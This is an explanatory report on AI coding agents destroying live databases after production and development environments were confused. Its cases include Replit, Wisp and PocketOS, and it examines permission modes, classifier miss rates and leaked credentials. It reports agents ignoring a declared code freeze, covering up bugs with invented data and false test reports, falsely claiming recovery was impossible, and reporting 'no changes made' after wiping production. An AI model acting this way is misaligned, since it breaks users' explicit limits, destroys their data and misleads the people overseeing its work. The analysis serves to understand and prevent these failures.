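# Confusion between production and development environments in AI agent deployments

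## What separates production from development, and what an agent inherits

AI agents that write code or run servers sometimes delete live data when they, or the people who gave them the task, mistake the live system for a test system. An agent here is a language model that runs commands and calls services in a loop to complete a task. Production is the live system, with the data that users depend on. A development environment is where programmers write and try out software, and its data can be lost without harming anyone. Many teams also have staging, a copy of production where they test changes before release.

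Two deletions made the problem widely known. In July 2025, an agent on the app-building service Replit deleted a user's live database. In 2026, an agent at PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses rely on, deleted the company's production database and its backups, reportedly while working on a staging task (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*). Such deletions can happen without a software fault, because the command is valid, the login works, and the database executes it correctly. This kind of error is called a wrong-target action, meaning a valid operation on an object the user did not mean.

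### One shop, two databases

A small online tea shop might run a program that shows the products, takes orders and writes each order to a database. The live database holds 40,000 orders from paying customers. The programmer also keeps a test database with thirty invented orders, which she wipes and refills several times a day because that is the quickest way to check that new code works from a clean start. When she adds gift vouchers, she writes the code on her laptop, runs it against the invented orders, tries it again on staging, and only then puts it on the live site.

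The program finds its database through a connection string, one line of text that gives the database's address and login. The shop's two might look like this:

```
host=10.0.4.17 dbname=shop user=shop password=maple
host=10.0.4.71 dbname=shop user=shop password=cedar
```

The upper line leads to the test database and the lower one to the live database, but you can't tell that from either line. The program usually reads the string from an environment variable, a named setting that it looks up when it runs. (Here, "environment" doesn't refer to production or development.) Programmers often keep these variables in a .env file, a text file in the project folder. If the lower line replaces the upper one, the same code with the same wipe-and-refill command deletes 40,000 real orders.

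Software engineers deliberately made development and production interchangeable. The Twelve-Factor App, a well-known set of rules for building web applications, treats a database as an "attached resource". The program reaches it through an address and credentials in its configuration, so a team can swap one database for another by changing those settings. Another of the rules, *Dev/prod parity*, is to keep development, staging and production as similar as possible. This is good advice, since a test on a system unlike the real one proves little, but it also removes most of the signs a person or an agent could use to tell which environment they are working in.

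### Barriers and conventions

The tea shop can keep its environments apart in several ways, and it helps to compare them by what happens when somebody sends a command to the wrong environment.

The minimum separation is to keep the invented orders and the real ones in different databases, so that wiping one leaves the other alone. This doesn't stop a misdirected command, because the live database will carry out a deletion for anyone logged in with the right to delete. Separate credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that let a program act on a system, protect better. If the live server has no record of the test login, it refuses the connection, whatever the programmer believed she was doing. This protection lasts only as long as the live password stays out of her working session, so one forgotten line in a .env file that contains the password is enough to end it.

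Separate accounts with the hosting company protect more, because a credential from the development account gives no access to anything in the production account unless somebody grants it. A command to delete the whole server then fails, as does a command to delete some rows. With separate networks, the live database accepts connections only from the shop's own servers, so a laptop cannot reach it even with the correct password.

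Machines enforce the separation of credentials, accounts and networks, but much of what teams call separation is only convention. Somebody names a database `shop_live`, colors the command line red on production servers, or writes in the team's handbook that nobody changes the live database from a laptop. These measures work if the reader notices and complies. The same distinction applies to Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code program enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt or in the project's file of standing instructions (CLAUDE.md) shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

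Some measures combine convention and enforcement. For example, a team can commit a ready-made container, an isolated workspace with its own files and network rules, to its code repository for every developer to use. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* calls this "a convention rather than an enforcement boundary", since nothing compels a developer to start the agent inside the container. If the developer does start it there, the container's isolation is enforced for that session.

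### The agent's loop and the user's permissions

A coding agent consists of a model and a surrounding program, the harness. As Ji and colleagues describe it, the model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a service call, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn is complete. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to "fix the failing tests". Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. Longer tasks chain dozens of actions, each chosen based on the previous result.

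Suppose the tea shop's programmer makes that request and the first error is a missing table. Rebuilding the database from its scripts is a reasonable next step, but whether it is harmless depends on the connection string in use. She didn't mention the connection string in her request, and the error message may not show it.

An agent's commands normally run with the user's own permissions, so the agent doesn't need a separate login. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." If a programmer signed in to a hosting company's command-line tool last week to look at a bill, and the sign-in is still valid, the agent can use it today for something else.

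*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off per-command approval because the confirmations interrupted their work. Their development environments also contained credentials that reached production databases. During routine debugging, two of the agents ran DROP TABLE, the command that deletes a database table, on production. Both tables were scratch tables that the developer had just made, and the company lost nothing, but no control in the setup distinguished scratch tables from critical ones before the command ran. The three researchers work for a security firm, keep the underlying records confidential, and offer the case as an illustration, so it does not show how common this setup is.

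Products differ in how much of the user's access they pass on by default. Claude Code includes a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit the files and network addresses that shell commands can reach, but it is off by default. Even with the sandbox on, some helper programs that Claude Code starts keep the user's full access. In the version that Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documented in May 2026, sandboxed commands could by default read nearly every file on the computer, including any stored passwords outside the blocked folders.

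OpenAI's agent, Codex, starts with less access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its commands have no network access by default and can write only within the current workspace. In the cloud version, secrets are available during setup and are removed before the agent starts. Because the network is off by default, Codex can't use a live connection string in a .env file to connect until the user enables access.

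### What the human sees

Between the model's proposal and its execution, the harness can stop and ask. How often it does so is a setting. The main modes of Claude Code, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out, give the user very different views of the same session:

| Mode | What runs without asking | What reaches the user |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads only | A prompt before most edits, commands and network calls |
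| Accept edits | Reads, file edits, common file commands | A prompt before other commands |
| Plan | Reads, and exploratory commands that pass an automated check | A plan to approve before any edit |
| Auto | Whatever passes a check by a second model | A notice when the check blocks an action |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Almost no prompts |

Even in manual mode, the approval prompt may not show which database a command will act on, because the command need not name it. A request to approve `npm run db:reset` can look identical in development and production.

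Users also seldom refuse permission prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of them and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This widely cited figure isn't broken down by type of command, so we can't tell how many of those prompts should have been refused, and most were probably for harmless actions. By August 2026 the share had risen to 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, so they do seem able to object when a question covers a whole course of action and comes up rarely.

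Anthropic also tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A developer guarding real data might do better, since the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at risk. It is harder to explain the decline over a session by the artificial setting.

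Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode's second model, the classifier, blocks production deployments and migrations (scripted changes to a database's structure) by default, but lets the agent read .env files and send credentials to the service they belong to.

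When Claude Code sends an action to the classifier, it includes the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the results of earlier commands, so that hostile text in a file cannot sway the decision. If the live address appears only in a file that the agent read, the classifier has to judge the next command without it. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

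### The human precedent

People made this kind of mistake long before agents did. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the best-documented case. GitLab.com, a code-hosting site, ran on a primary database server and a secondary that held a standby copy. Late in the evening, the secondary fell too far behind to catch up, so the engineers had to empty its data directory and copy everything over again. The copying tool hung without a useful message. At about 23:30 UTC, an engineer who suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind tried to wipe the secondary's directory again, but ran the command on the primary, whose name differed by one digit. The engineer noticed and stopped the command within a second or two, but it had already removed around 300 GB.

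GitLab could not restore the database from its nightly backups. The backup job used a version of the backup tool that did not match the database, so it had been stopping with an error each time. The warning emails never arrived because the receiving mail server rejected them as unsigned. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough, and the secondary was already empty. The only remaining copy of production was one that an engineer had loaded into staging about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Copying it back from slow, cheap disks took around 18 hours. GitLab lost the changes made since that copy, which it estimated included at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts.

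Both servers belonged to production, so this was a wrong-server error, not a mix-up between test and live. The University of Cambridge's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019) describes a smaller case that did mix up the two, in which an old backup meant for a purpose-built test instance went onto the university's production instance.

GitLab responded by planning more frequent snapshots, automated tests of its backups, and command-line prompts that would make the host and environment more obvious. It preferred clearer prompts to stopping engineers from running certain commands, reasoning that such blocks cover only a few of the ways to lose data. A clearer prompt is a convention that depends on somebody looking at it. An agent that submits commands and receives only their output may never see the prompt.

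### What an agent changes

An agent works faster than a human engineer, which shortens the time in which someone could stop a destructive command before it runs. GitLab's engineers spent about half an hour on the fault before the deletion, and a colleague could have questioned the diagnosis at any point. An agent can diagnose an error and delete the data before anyone has read the error message. Speed matters less after the command has run. GitLab's engineer reacted within seconds and was still too late, and a faster reaction would not have saved much.

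A rare mistake happens more often when more commands are issued. If, for illustration, one command in 10,000 goes to the wrong database, a person who issues twenty a day makes the mistake about once in two working years, while a team whose agents issue a thousand a day makes it every ten days. Asking a human to approve each command does not bring mistakes back down to the earlier frequency if the human's attention fades over the session, as it did among Anthropic's testers.

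Agents also lack a lasting memory of the setup. A programmer who once nearly wiped the live orders will remember which address is which. Anthropic explains that each new Claude Code session starts without the earlier conversations, and the agent knows the setup only through the project's files, its standing instructions and any notes it saved. During a long session, the harness condenses the conversation to save space, and Anthropic warns that this can remove a boundary the user stated earlier, such as "Don't touch the live database". For anyone who needs a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the program enforces. GitLab's engineers also lacked knowledge about their setup. They were misled by a silent wait that a colleague who was absent that night knew was normal, but their written procedures did not mention it.

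Undoing the damage is harder than users of coding agents may expect. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can let the agent try something and then restore the files. Restoring them does not reverse changes to databases, outside services or deployments.

An agent can evidently target a production database without mistaking it for a development one. Anthropic distinguishes "honest mistakes", such as treating a shared resource as a test resource, from overeager behavior, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. Its internal incident log includes an attempt to run migrations against a production database, which Anthropic classes as overeager.

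## App builders that kept the editor and the live app on one database

The tea shop's programmer can confuse two databases, but until the second half of 2025, an app on Replit normally had only one. Whatever the agent did to the database while building the app, it also did to the live data.

### How an app builder works

Replit is an app builder, a service that writes and runs software for its users. Platformer wrote in 2026 that the user types a sentence and an agent designs, writes, tests, publishes and hosts the app. People call this vibe coding when the user leaves the technical decisions to the agent. In Replit's browser-based editor, the user talks to the agent and tries out the app in a preview, a running copy that isn't public yet. Publishing gives the app a public address and keeps it running for visitors.

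An app that stores data, such as bookings or contacts, also needs a database. Replit's agent set one up with Neon, a database company, so the user didn't have to open a hosting account or handle a connection string.

Suppose the tea shop's owner, who can't program, builds a customer list this way. With one database, she can enter her first thirty customers while trying out the preview, and they are still there when she publishes. If she later asks for a birthday field, the agent adds a column to the table and the live app has it at once. With two databases, somebody has to repeat that change on the live one without losing any rows, which takes a migration, a procedure she has probably never heard of.

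Replit's engineers gave much the same reason for once using a shared database by default. Thom writes in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that this made changes simple but put deployments at risk. Replit's *Development and production databases* now warns that, with a shared database, unintended changes during development could affect the published app.

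The old system also shared databases between apps. When a user forked an app (made a copy to modify), the copy kept the original's connection string. Both apps and their published versions then used the same database, so an experiment in the copy could change the original's live data.

### Nine days of building

Jason Lemkin is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the subscription software business. In July 2025 he was using Replit to build a web app around a database of business contacts and posting about his progress on X. Replit's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that the work took more than 100 hours over nine days. Lemkin later wrote in SaaStr's *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production* that he had been spending on Replit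 at a rate of $8,000 a month.

Before the deletion, Lemkin had complained that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and false test reports, and it had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. He declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent to change nothing without permission. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The same rule was in replit.md, the project's file of standing instructions, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

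A software team that freezes its code can usually lock the release system so that it rejects changes from anyone. Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction to the model, and nothing in Replit blocked commands that violated it. SaaStr says a true freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit and makes the same complaint about all vibe-coding platforms, but it gives evidence only for Replit.

Lemkin left the project after ordering the freeze and came back to find the records gone, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. When he questioned the agent, it said that the database had appeared empty and that it had then run `npm run db:push` without permission. A command of that name normally changes a database's tables to match the definitions in the project's code. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Tom's Hardware's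 *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* puts Lemkin's discovery on the ninth day of the project, while Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* puts the deletion on the eighth.

### The rollback that worked

Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. The agent replied that rollback would not work and that it had destroyed all versions of the database, which was false.

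Replit already had a rollback feature, and its quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, listed database changes among the things it reversed. The feature relied on Neon's storage, which keeps a history of every change, typically for up to seven days. To show an app as it was three days ago, Replit uses Neon to create a branch of the database from that moment. This is almost instant because the branch refers to the stored history instead of copying all the data. Replit then connects a temporary preview to the branch and loads the matching version of the code.

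According to SaaStr, the agent couldn't consult Replit's internal documentation on backups but answered confidently anyway. Lemkin believed it at first. He had made no backups of his own, and if he had believed the agent for more than a week, the history needed for recovery might have expired.

The data was restored, but accounts differ on who did it. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while the Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin told Fortune that, given what he had since learned about AI, he would have challenged the agent's answer.

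### What Replit confirmed and what the agent wrote

In a post on X over the weekend, which NDTV reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. He called this "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible." He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem. According to Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom*, he also acknowledged that Replit had lacked a way to separate development databases from production ones.

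Most of the vivid details come from the agent's own answers to Lemkin, which he posted as screenshots:

| Claim | Who made it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in development deleted production data | Masad and Lemkin | Both sides agree |
| Development and live use shared one database | Masad and Lemkin | Replit's description of its older system |
| The agent ran `npm run db:push` during the freeze | The agent | Screenshots of its answer |
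| The database appeared empty beforehand | The agent | Screenshots of its answer |
| The agent "panicked" | The agent | None |
| Rollback was impossible | The agent | None, and the recovery disproved it |

A model asked to explain its own behavior writes a plausible explanation. It can draw on the conversation so far, which normally includes the commands it ran, so the statement about `db:push` is some evidence of what happened. There is no such record of panic, and a model trained on human writing can produce the sentence "I panicked" whatever led to the command, because people in trouble often say it.

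The agent's account of the command is also incomplete. If the database was empty before the push, something else had already removed the records. If the records were still there, the agent's query had failed or looked in the wrong place. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack noted, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

Some reporters repeated the agent's statements as fact. Analytics India Magazine reported that nobody could reverse the deletion. NDTV and Gizmodo wrote that the agent had wiped a codebase, although it had deleted the contents of Lemkin's database.

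Masad's statement does support the view that Lemkin himself was confused. According to SaaStr, he had never imagined that the preview and the live app would use the same database. It is less clear that the agent mistook one environment for the other, because the project had only one database. Checking the address before running the command would have revealed nothing suspicious. Ignoring the freeze was a separate failure, and a second database would have limited the damage but would not have made the agent obey the freeze.

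### Was it production at all?

The Stack thought the incident was overblown. It called "production" a grand word for a pet project that Lemkin had put together quickly to test Replit, and suggested that he hadn't read the manual. Lemkin partly agreed, saying that the agent had deleted real data but that the app was a demo, according to heise online. Runtime said that the incident was apparently isolated and had harmed no actual user data.

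Lemkin's later account supports the view that headlines about the loss of an entire company database exaggerated what was at stake. The contacts app had still not launched when he wrote it, partly because its login system was too complicated and had leaked data. SaaStr's main website and articles ran on a different system that the agent couldn't touch.

Replit kept the editor and the live app on one database even for apps with real customers. While it was introducing separate development and production databases, a user on its forum noticed that a database holding a published app's live data was now labeled "Development Database", and asked in the thread *Development Database?* where the production database was. There wasn't one yet, because Replit had changed the label before moving existing apps to two databases. Someone in the thread said they felt nervous whenever the agent pushed changes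 to live data.

### Replit's two databases

Replit released separate development and production databases in beta on the Monday after Masad's post. The beta gave developers a dedicated development database by default, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's documentation says every new app now gets a development database automatically. Replit creates the production database when the user first publishes, if the development database contains data.

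The agent can create and change tables in development but can only read production data, through a read replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes. An agent that ignored a freeze today, or mistook production for a test system, could not delete live records through this connection. A person can edit production data by hand, but must first open the production database and turn on editing.

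Changes to the structure of the database still have to reach the live app somehow. They do so in several steps:

1. The user asks for a feature, and the agent adds or removes tables and columns in the development database.
2. When the user publishes, Replit compares the structures of the two databases with drizzle-kit, a software tool that writes the migration needed to make production match.
3. Replit flags changes that could remove data, such as deleting a column that still contains values. If a table or column has a new name, it asks the user to confirm the rename.
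4. The user can try the app on a temporary copy of production with the changes already made.
5. Replit applies the migration to the real production database after the user approves it.

The question about renaming matters because comparing two database structures doesn't show whether a column was renamed or deleted. If the tea shop's owner has the column `phone` renamed to `mobile`, the comparison shows only that `phone` is gone and `mobile` is new. Unless she confirms the rename, the migration drops `phone` and every number in it.

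The agent can't delete live data directly, but it can delete a column in development, and publishing will delete it in production too if the owner approves. The owner has a warning and a test copy to help her decide, and publishing is a rarer and more serious decision than approving a shell command. But someone who can't program may not understand a warning about a dropped column.

Publishing transfers tables, columns and several kinds of rule about them, but not triggers (actions the database runs automatically when data changes), stored functions or permission grants. An app that relies on one of these can work in the preview and fail when live. Ordinary updates leave rows where they are, so the owner's test customers don't appear on the live site.

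Some users miss having a single database. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepts the reasons for two databases but finds having both annoying while an app is changing quickly, and asks how to go back. Another suggests putting the development database's address and login into the production settings, which would recreate the setup Lemkin had.

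Recovery has changed too. In the guide that The Stack quoted in 2025, a rollback included database changes. According to Replit, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged by default, and the user has to select "Database" to roll back the development database as well. Restoring the production database to a chosen moment is a separate operation, so a rollback after losing live records will restore the old code but not the records.

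### One name with two values

A Replit app uses the same code in the editor and on the live site, and in both places the code reads its connection string from an environment variable called `DATABASE_URL`. The variable holds the address of the development database in the editor, in the shell (the editor's command line) and in the agent's sessions. In the published app, it holds the address of the production database. The Twelve-Factor App recommends this interchangeability, but on Replit the platform fills in the value and the user may never see it.

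The variable `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT` can also easily mislead. It may be set to `production` in the same shell where `DATABASE_URL` points to the development database. Replit explains that `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT` describes Replit's own platform, not the user's app. `REPLIT_DEPLOYMENT=1` identifies a published app.

A person or an agent who trusted `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT` would usually err on the safe side and treat test data as live. But a script that checks the variable to decide whether to send real emails could send them from the editor. A developer who has learned to ignore the word "production" in this variable may also ignore it where it is accurate. The label is wrong for distinguishing development from production, even if an agent reads it correctly.

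Two projects can have identical connection strings but separate databases, because the built-in development connection uses the same address inside every project. But if a single app's development and production strings contain the same endpoint ID, the app may still be running on one shared database.

For this reason, Replit's recommended check doesn't stop at names. The user finds out which variable the code reads, looks for other database connections among the project's stored secrets, and compares the newest rows in the production database with what the live app shows. If a customer placed an order a minute ago and it appears in that database, the live app is writing there, whatever the variables are called. (The agent's read-only copy can lag slightly, so a very recent order may take a moment to show up in it.)

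Searching the secrets is necessary because Replit separates development from production only for the databases it manages. A user can store the connection string of an outside database under a name such as `SUPABASE_DATABASE_URL`, and code that reads this variable will use that database. Replit's database tool doesn't display the outside database, and the read-only rule for Replit's production databases doesn't protect it. A command that uses the connection string can delete data if the login in the string has permission to do so.

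### Projects from before the split

In July 2025, Replit expected the separation to reach all apps within a few weeks without users having to do anything, heise online reported. It took much longer for some older projects.

The current arrangement applies in full to projects whose development database runs on Helium, Replit's own database infrastructure. According to Replit, new projects have used Helium for development since December 4, 2025, while production databases run on Neon. If a project's development database is still on Neon, the user has to turn on "Create production database" in the publishing settings, as Replit's *Create production database when publishing* explains. A separate switch copies the current development data into production. This is convenient for a first launch, but it overwrites the contents of any existing production database.

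Replit is automatically moving the remaining development databases to Helium. Each move starts when somebody opens the project in the editor, so if an app has been running since 2025 without anyone opening its project there, its database may not have moved yet. Moving the development database doesn't necessarily give a published app its own production database.

Replit set a firmer deadline for forked apps. As late as spring 2026, some published apps were still using the development database of the app they had been copied from. In *Fix a published app using a shared database*, Replit told the owners to move their data before June 8, 2026, when it would shut the shared databases down. Owners who did nothing risked losing data permanently. The shutdown date was almost eleven months after the deletion of Lemkin's data.

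During the move to Helium, Replit changed `DATABASE_URL` to the new address and saved the old connection string in the project's secrets as `NEON_DATABASE_URL`. In most projects, the old string led to a development database that the app no longer used. But if a published fork still depended on the original app's database, the string saved in the original project's secrets as an old development connection gave access to the fork's live data.

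## How production credentials reach an agent's session

Replit sets `DATABASE_URL` for the user. A programmer who runs Claude Code or Codex on her own computer manages such settings herself, and they accumulate in project folders, terminal windows and the saved logins of command-line tools. The agent can use much of what it finds there, including live credentials she has forgotten.

### Three .env files and one test command

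Most web frameworks, the ready-made code that programmers build sites on, accept several `.env` files in one project so that personal and test settings can differ from the shared ones. Suppose the tea shop's site uses the framework Next.js. At first the shop had only its live database, and the programmer put its connection string in `.env`. Later she created the test database and put its connection string in `.env.local`, the usual place for settings that apply to one computer. Then she added `.env.test` to make the tests print less.

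```
.env         DATABASE_URL=postgres://shop:cedar@10.0.4.71/shop
.env.local   DATABASE_URL=postgres://shop:maple@10.0.4.17/shop
.env.test    LOG_LEVEL=silent
```

The live database is still at 10.0.4.71. Next.js checks five places in a fixed order for each variable and uses the first value it finds. Another variable, `NODE_ENV`, determines which files it checks. Starting the site on her laptop with `npm run dev` sets `NODE_ENV` to `development`. Running `npm test` starts Jest, a common test program, which sets it to `test`.

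| Where Next.js looks for `DATABASE_URL` | `npm run dev` | `npm test` |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Variables already set in the terminal | Not set | Not set |
| 2. `.env.development.local` or `.env.test.local` | No such file | No such file |
| 3. `.env.local` | Test database, search ends | Skipped |
| 4. `.env.development` or `.env.test` | Not reached | File has no `DATABASE_URL` |
| 5. `.env` | Not reached | **Live database** |

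Next.js skips `.env.local` during tests so that they give the same result on every programmer's computer. Here, that means the tests connect to the live database. Like many test suites, this one begins by emptying the tables and loading sample rows, so it would delete the 40,000 orders before the first test ran.

Nothing looks wrong beforehand, since the site in her browser shows the thirty invented orders. An agent that checks `.env.local` before running the tests will find the test address there and go ahead. To learn which database the tests use, it would have to print the variable from inside the test process or work through the loading order above. Adding a line with the test database's address to `.env.test` would have prevented the problem.

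Other tools in the same folder may load different environment files. Prisma, a widely used tool for managing a database's tables from code, loaded `.env` and ignored `.env.local` in versions up to 6. A Prisma command run in the tea shop's folder would then reach the live database, even though the site itself used the test one.

### Credentials outside the project folder

The first place in the table is easy to overlook because it isn't a file. Every program receives a copy of the environment variables of the program that started it. If the programmer typed `export DATABASE_URL=...` yesterday to look up a customer's order, and starts Claude Code in the same terminal window today, the agent and every command it runs receive the production connection string. That value also overrides all three files, so correcting `.env` changes nothing. Closing the window removes the variable, unless she put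 the line in her shell's startup file, which sets it again in every new window.

The agent may also receive the secrets in a .env file without looking for the file. In *From .env to Leakage*, a post for the security firm Knostic, Goldberg reports that Claude Code loads such secrets automatically.

Command-line tools for cloud services keep their logins in the user's home folder, and some also save a default target. For example, `kubectl`, the tool for Kubernetes (a system for running programs on a group of servers, called a cluster), keeps a file that lists the user's clusters and logins and records which combination is the current "context". If the user switches the context to production on Monday to read some logs and doesn't switch it back, an agent that runs `kubectl delete` on Tuesday without naming a context will delete from production, even in a different terminal window. Nothing in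 the command or the project folder identifies the cluster.

Database programs can also use saved passwords. PostgreSQL, the database system that several of the companies in these incidents use, comes with a client called `psql` that can read them from a file named `.pgpass`. An agent that knows only the live server's address, perhaps from a comment in the code, can then log in without handling a password.

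An agent can also reach production through a connected tool. Many agents can call outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools. A database tool that a user connects this way normally has its own connection string in its own settings. The agent sends queries and gets rows back, and may never see the database's address. The project's .env files don't affect the tool. In a single session, the agent could therefore reach the test database through the site's code and the live one through the tool.

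Access tokens, such as the one for the hosting company Railway in the PocketOS deletion, can come in by any of these routes.

### The stray file at Wisp

Wisp, a blogging-software company, lost its production database because of a forgotten .env file. The first sign was a returning user who logged in and got a new account, according to *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, which the company posted in July 2026. Engineers looked for a mass deletion in the application's logs, a bad release and a faulty scheduled job, and found none.

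They then checked the database's catalog, the internal tables where PostgreSQL keeps records about its own contents. Unlike the empty table itself, the catalog can show whether somebody deleted the rows or destroyed the table and created a new one with the same name.

| Check | Result | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the user table | Three, all newer than the suspected time | Every earlier account was gone |
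| Prisma's list of applied migrations | Missing | Something had reset the structure, not just the data |
| PostgreSQL's estimate of rows per table | −1 for every business table | The tables were new and PostgreSQL had not yet measured them |
| PostgreSQL's count of deleted rows | Near zero | No mass deletion of rows |
| A group of tables that Prisma didn't manage | Intact, with months of data | The damage stopped where Prisma's control stopped |

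Wisp concluded from the last result that only a Prisma command could have done it. That goes slightly too far, since a script that dropped the same groups of tables would leave the same pattern. But the conclusion helped the engineers decide where to search next. They ruled out the automated release system, whose files contained only two safe Prisma commands, and the cloud provider's logs showed nothing unusual.

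A search of developers' folders for production connection strings found a .env file with owner-level credentials for the production database. The file was in a throwaway worktree, an extra working copy of the code that Git can create for a side task. Somebody had left it there after a debugging session.

Claude Code saves a transcript of every session on the user's computer, and this machine had nearly 2,000 of them. The engineers searched them for destructive Prisma commands. One matching file had last changed during the incident, and it came from a session in that worktree. In it, the agent had run Prisma's `migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, with these settings:

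```
--to-url "$PROD" --shadow-database-url "$PROD"
```

The first specifies the database to inspect, and the second specifies a disposable shadow database that Prisma empties and rebuilds to make the comparison. The agent had given the production database for both, so Prisma emptied and rebuilt it.

Seconds before the command, the agent wrote, "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported, "Prod is completely healthy. No changes made: all read-only." The command is timestamped 14:32:39 UTC in the transcript, and the earliest new account in the emptied database dates from 14:33:51, 72 seconds later.

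The Wisp transcript is better evidence than the Replit agent's answers to Lemkin, which the agent gave under questioning after the loss. The Wisp agent wrote its first note before anything had gone wrong, and the transcript also includes the command itself. The note doesn't prove what the agent believed, but the agent had no visible reason to misdescribe a check that it expected to be harmless. The account comes only from the company, though its separate pieces of evidence are consistent with each other.

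Wisp describes the agent as having inherited whatever credentials were in scope, without seeking out production. But the agent seems to have known which database it was using, because in the quoted lines it put a variable called `PROD` into the command and then reported on the health of "Prod". It was mistaken about what the command would do. A correct label on the environment would not have helped, because the agent already had one. Removing the .env file would have left the command without a live login, and if the login had been read-only, PostgreSQL would have blocked the command from dropping the tables.

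### Approvals that store the password

An agent can also leave a credential behind for later sessions. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again" when Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the program adds a rule to `.claude/settings.local.json`, a settings file in the project folder. The rule is sometimes a general pattern but often the exact command (TechSpot, *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys*, 2026). In that case, any database password in the command is stored in the file as plain text.

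From November 1 to 3, 2026, the security firm Apiiro searched public code on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and found 104,185 copies of Claude Code's settings file. It published the results early that month, and IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) gives the fullest account of its method. Apiiro counted a value as a real secret if it matched the format of a known provider's keys, or if it was a password or token that appeared together with the address of a publicly reachable server. It found 1,379 different secrets in 1,122 of the files, about 1.1%.

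Apiiro found another 734 secrets in older versions of the file, which Git keeps even after someone edits or deletes the file. Including those in shared settings files and saved agent conversations, it found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

Database passwords were the largest group in the current files, at 379. The files also contained 43 logins for public servers and 122 keys that give service-level access to databases hosted by Supabase. Half of the affected repositories had exposed their file for at least 217 days, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

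Apiiro didn't try any of the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked, though one organization that it notified confirmed that its key was live. The count also doesn't distinguish production from development, so a password for a staging server with a public address counts the same as one for the live database. Apiiro sells security products, which gives it a commercial interest in the result. An earlier scan by another security firm, Lakera, shows that the problem extends beyond GitHub. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera checked about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. It found the settings file in 428 of them, and 33 of those files contained live credentials.

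To keep the file private, Claude Code adds the file's name to the user's personal Git ignore list the first time it writes one in a repository. That list stays on one computer. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives three situations where this protection fails: the folder becomes a repository only later, someone copies the project to another machine, or Git is already tracking the file. In the last case, Claude Code writes each new permanent approval to the tracked file without notifying the user.

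Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, responded that people had created and committed the exposed files by hand. Apiiro traced 1,105 repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit (a saved set of changes) listing Claude as co-author had altered the file. This makes Cherny's account doubtful as a general explanation, though a user may still have told the agent to commit everything in the folder. Cherny also said that Anthropic was looking for ways to prevent the problem, and advised people to use auto mode instead of permission rules. Slashdot reports that he replied "good catch" when a reader pointed out that auto mode also sometimes asks about a sensitive command and can then save it in the same way.

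Secret scanners, which search code for passwords and keys, missed many of the files. In Apiiro's test, gitleaks flagged 564 of the 1,122 files, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed the same 215. According to IT Post, such tools are good at recognizing the formats of known keys, but a password in the middle of a database command looks like an ordinary word.

Apiiro's search could count only the copies that strangers could read, but private copies matter just as much for confusion between environments. A programmer who approves one query on the live database this way leaves the live password in the project folder, where an agent in a later session can read it and use it in a different command.

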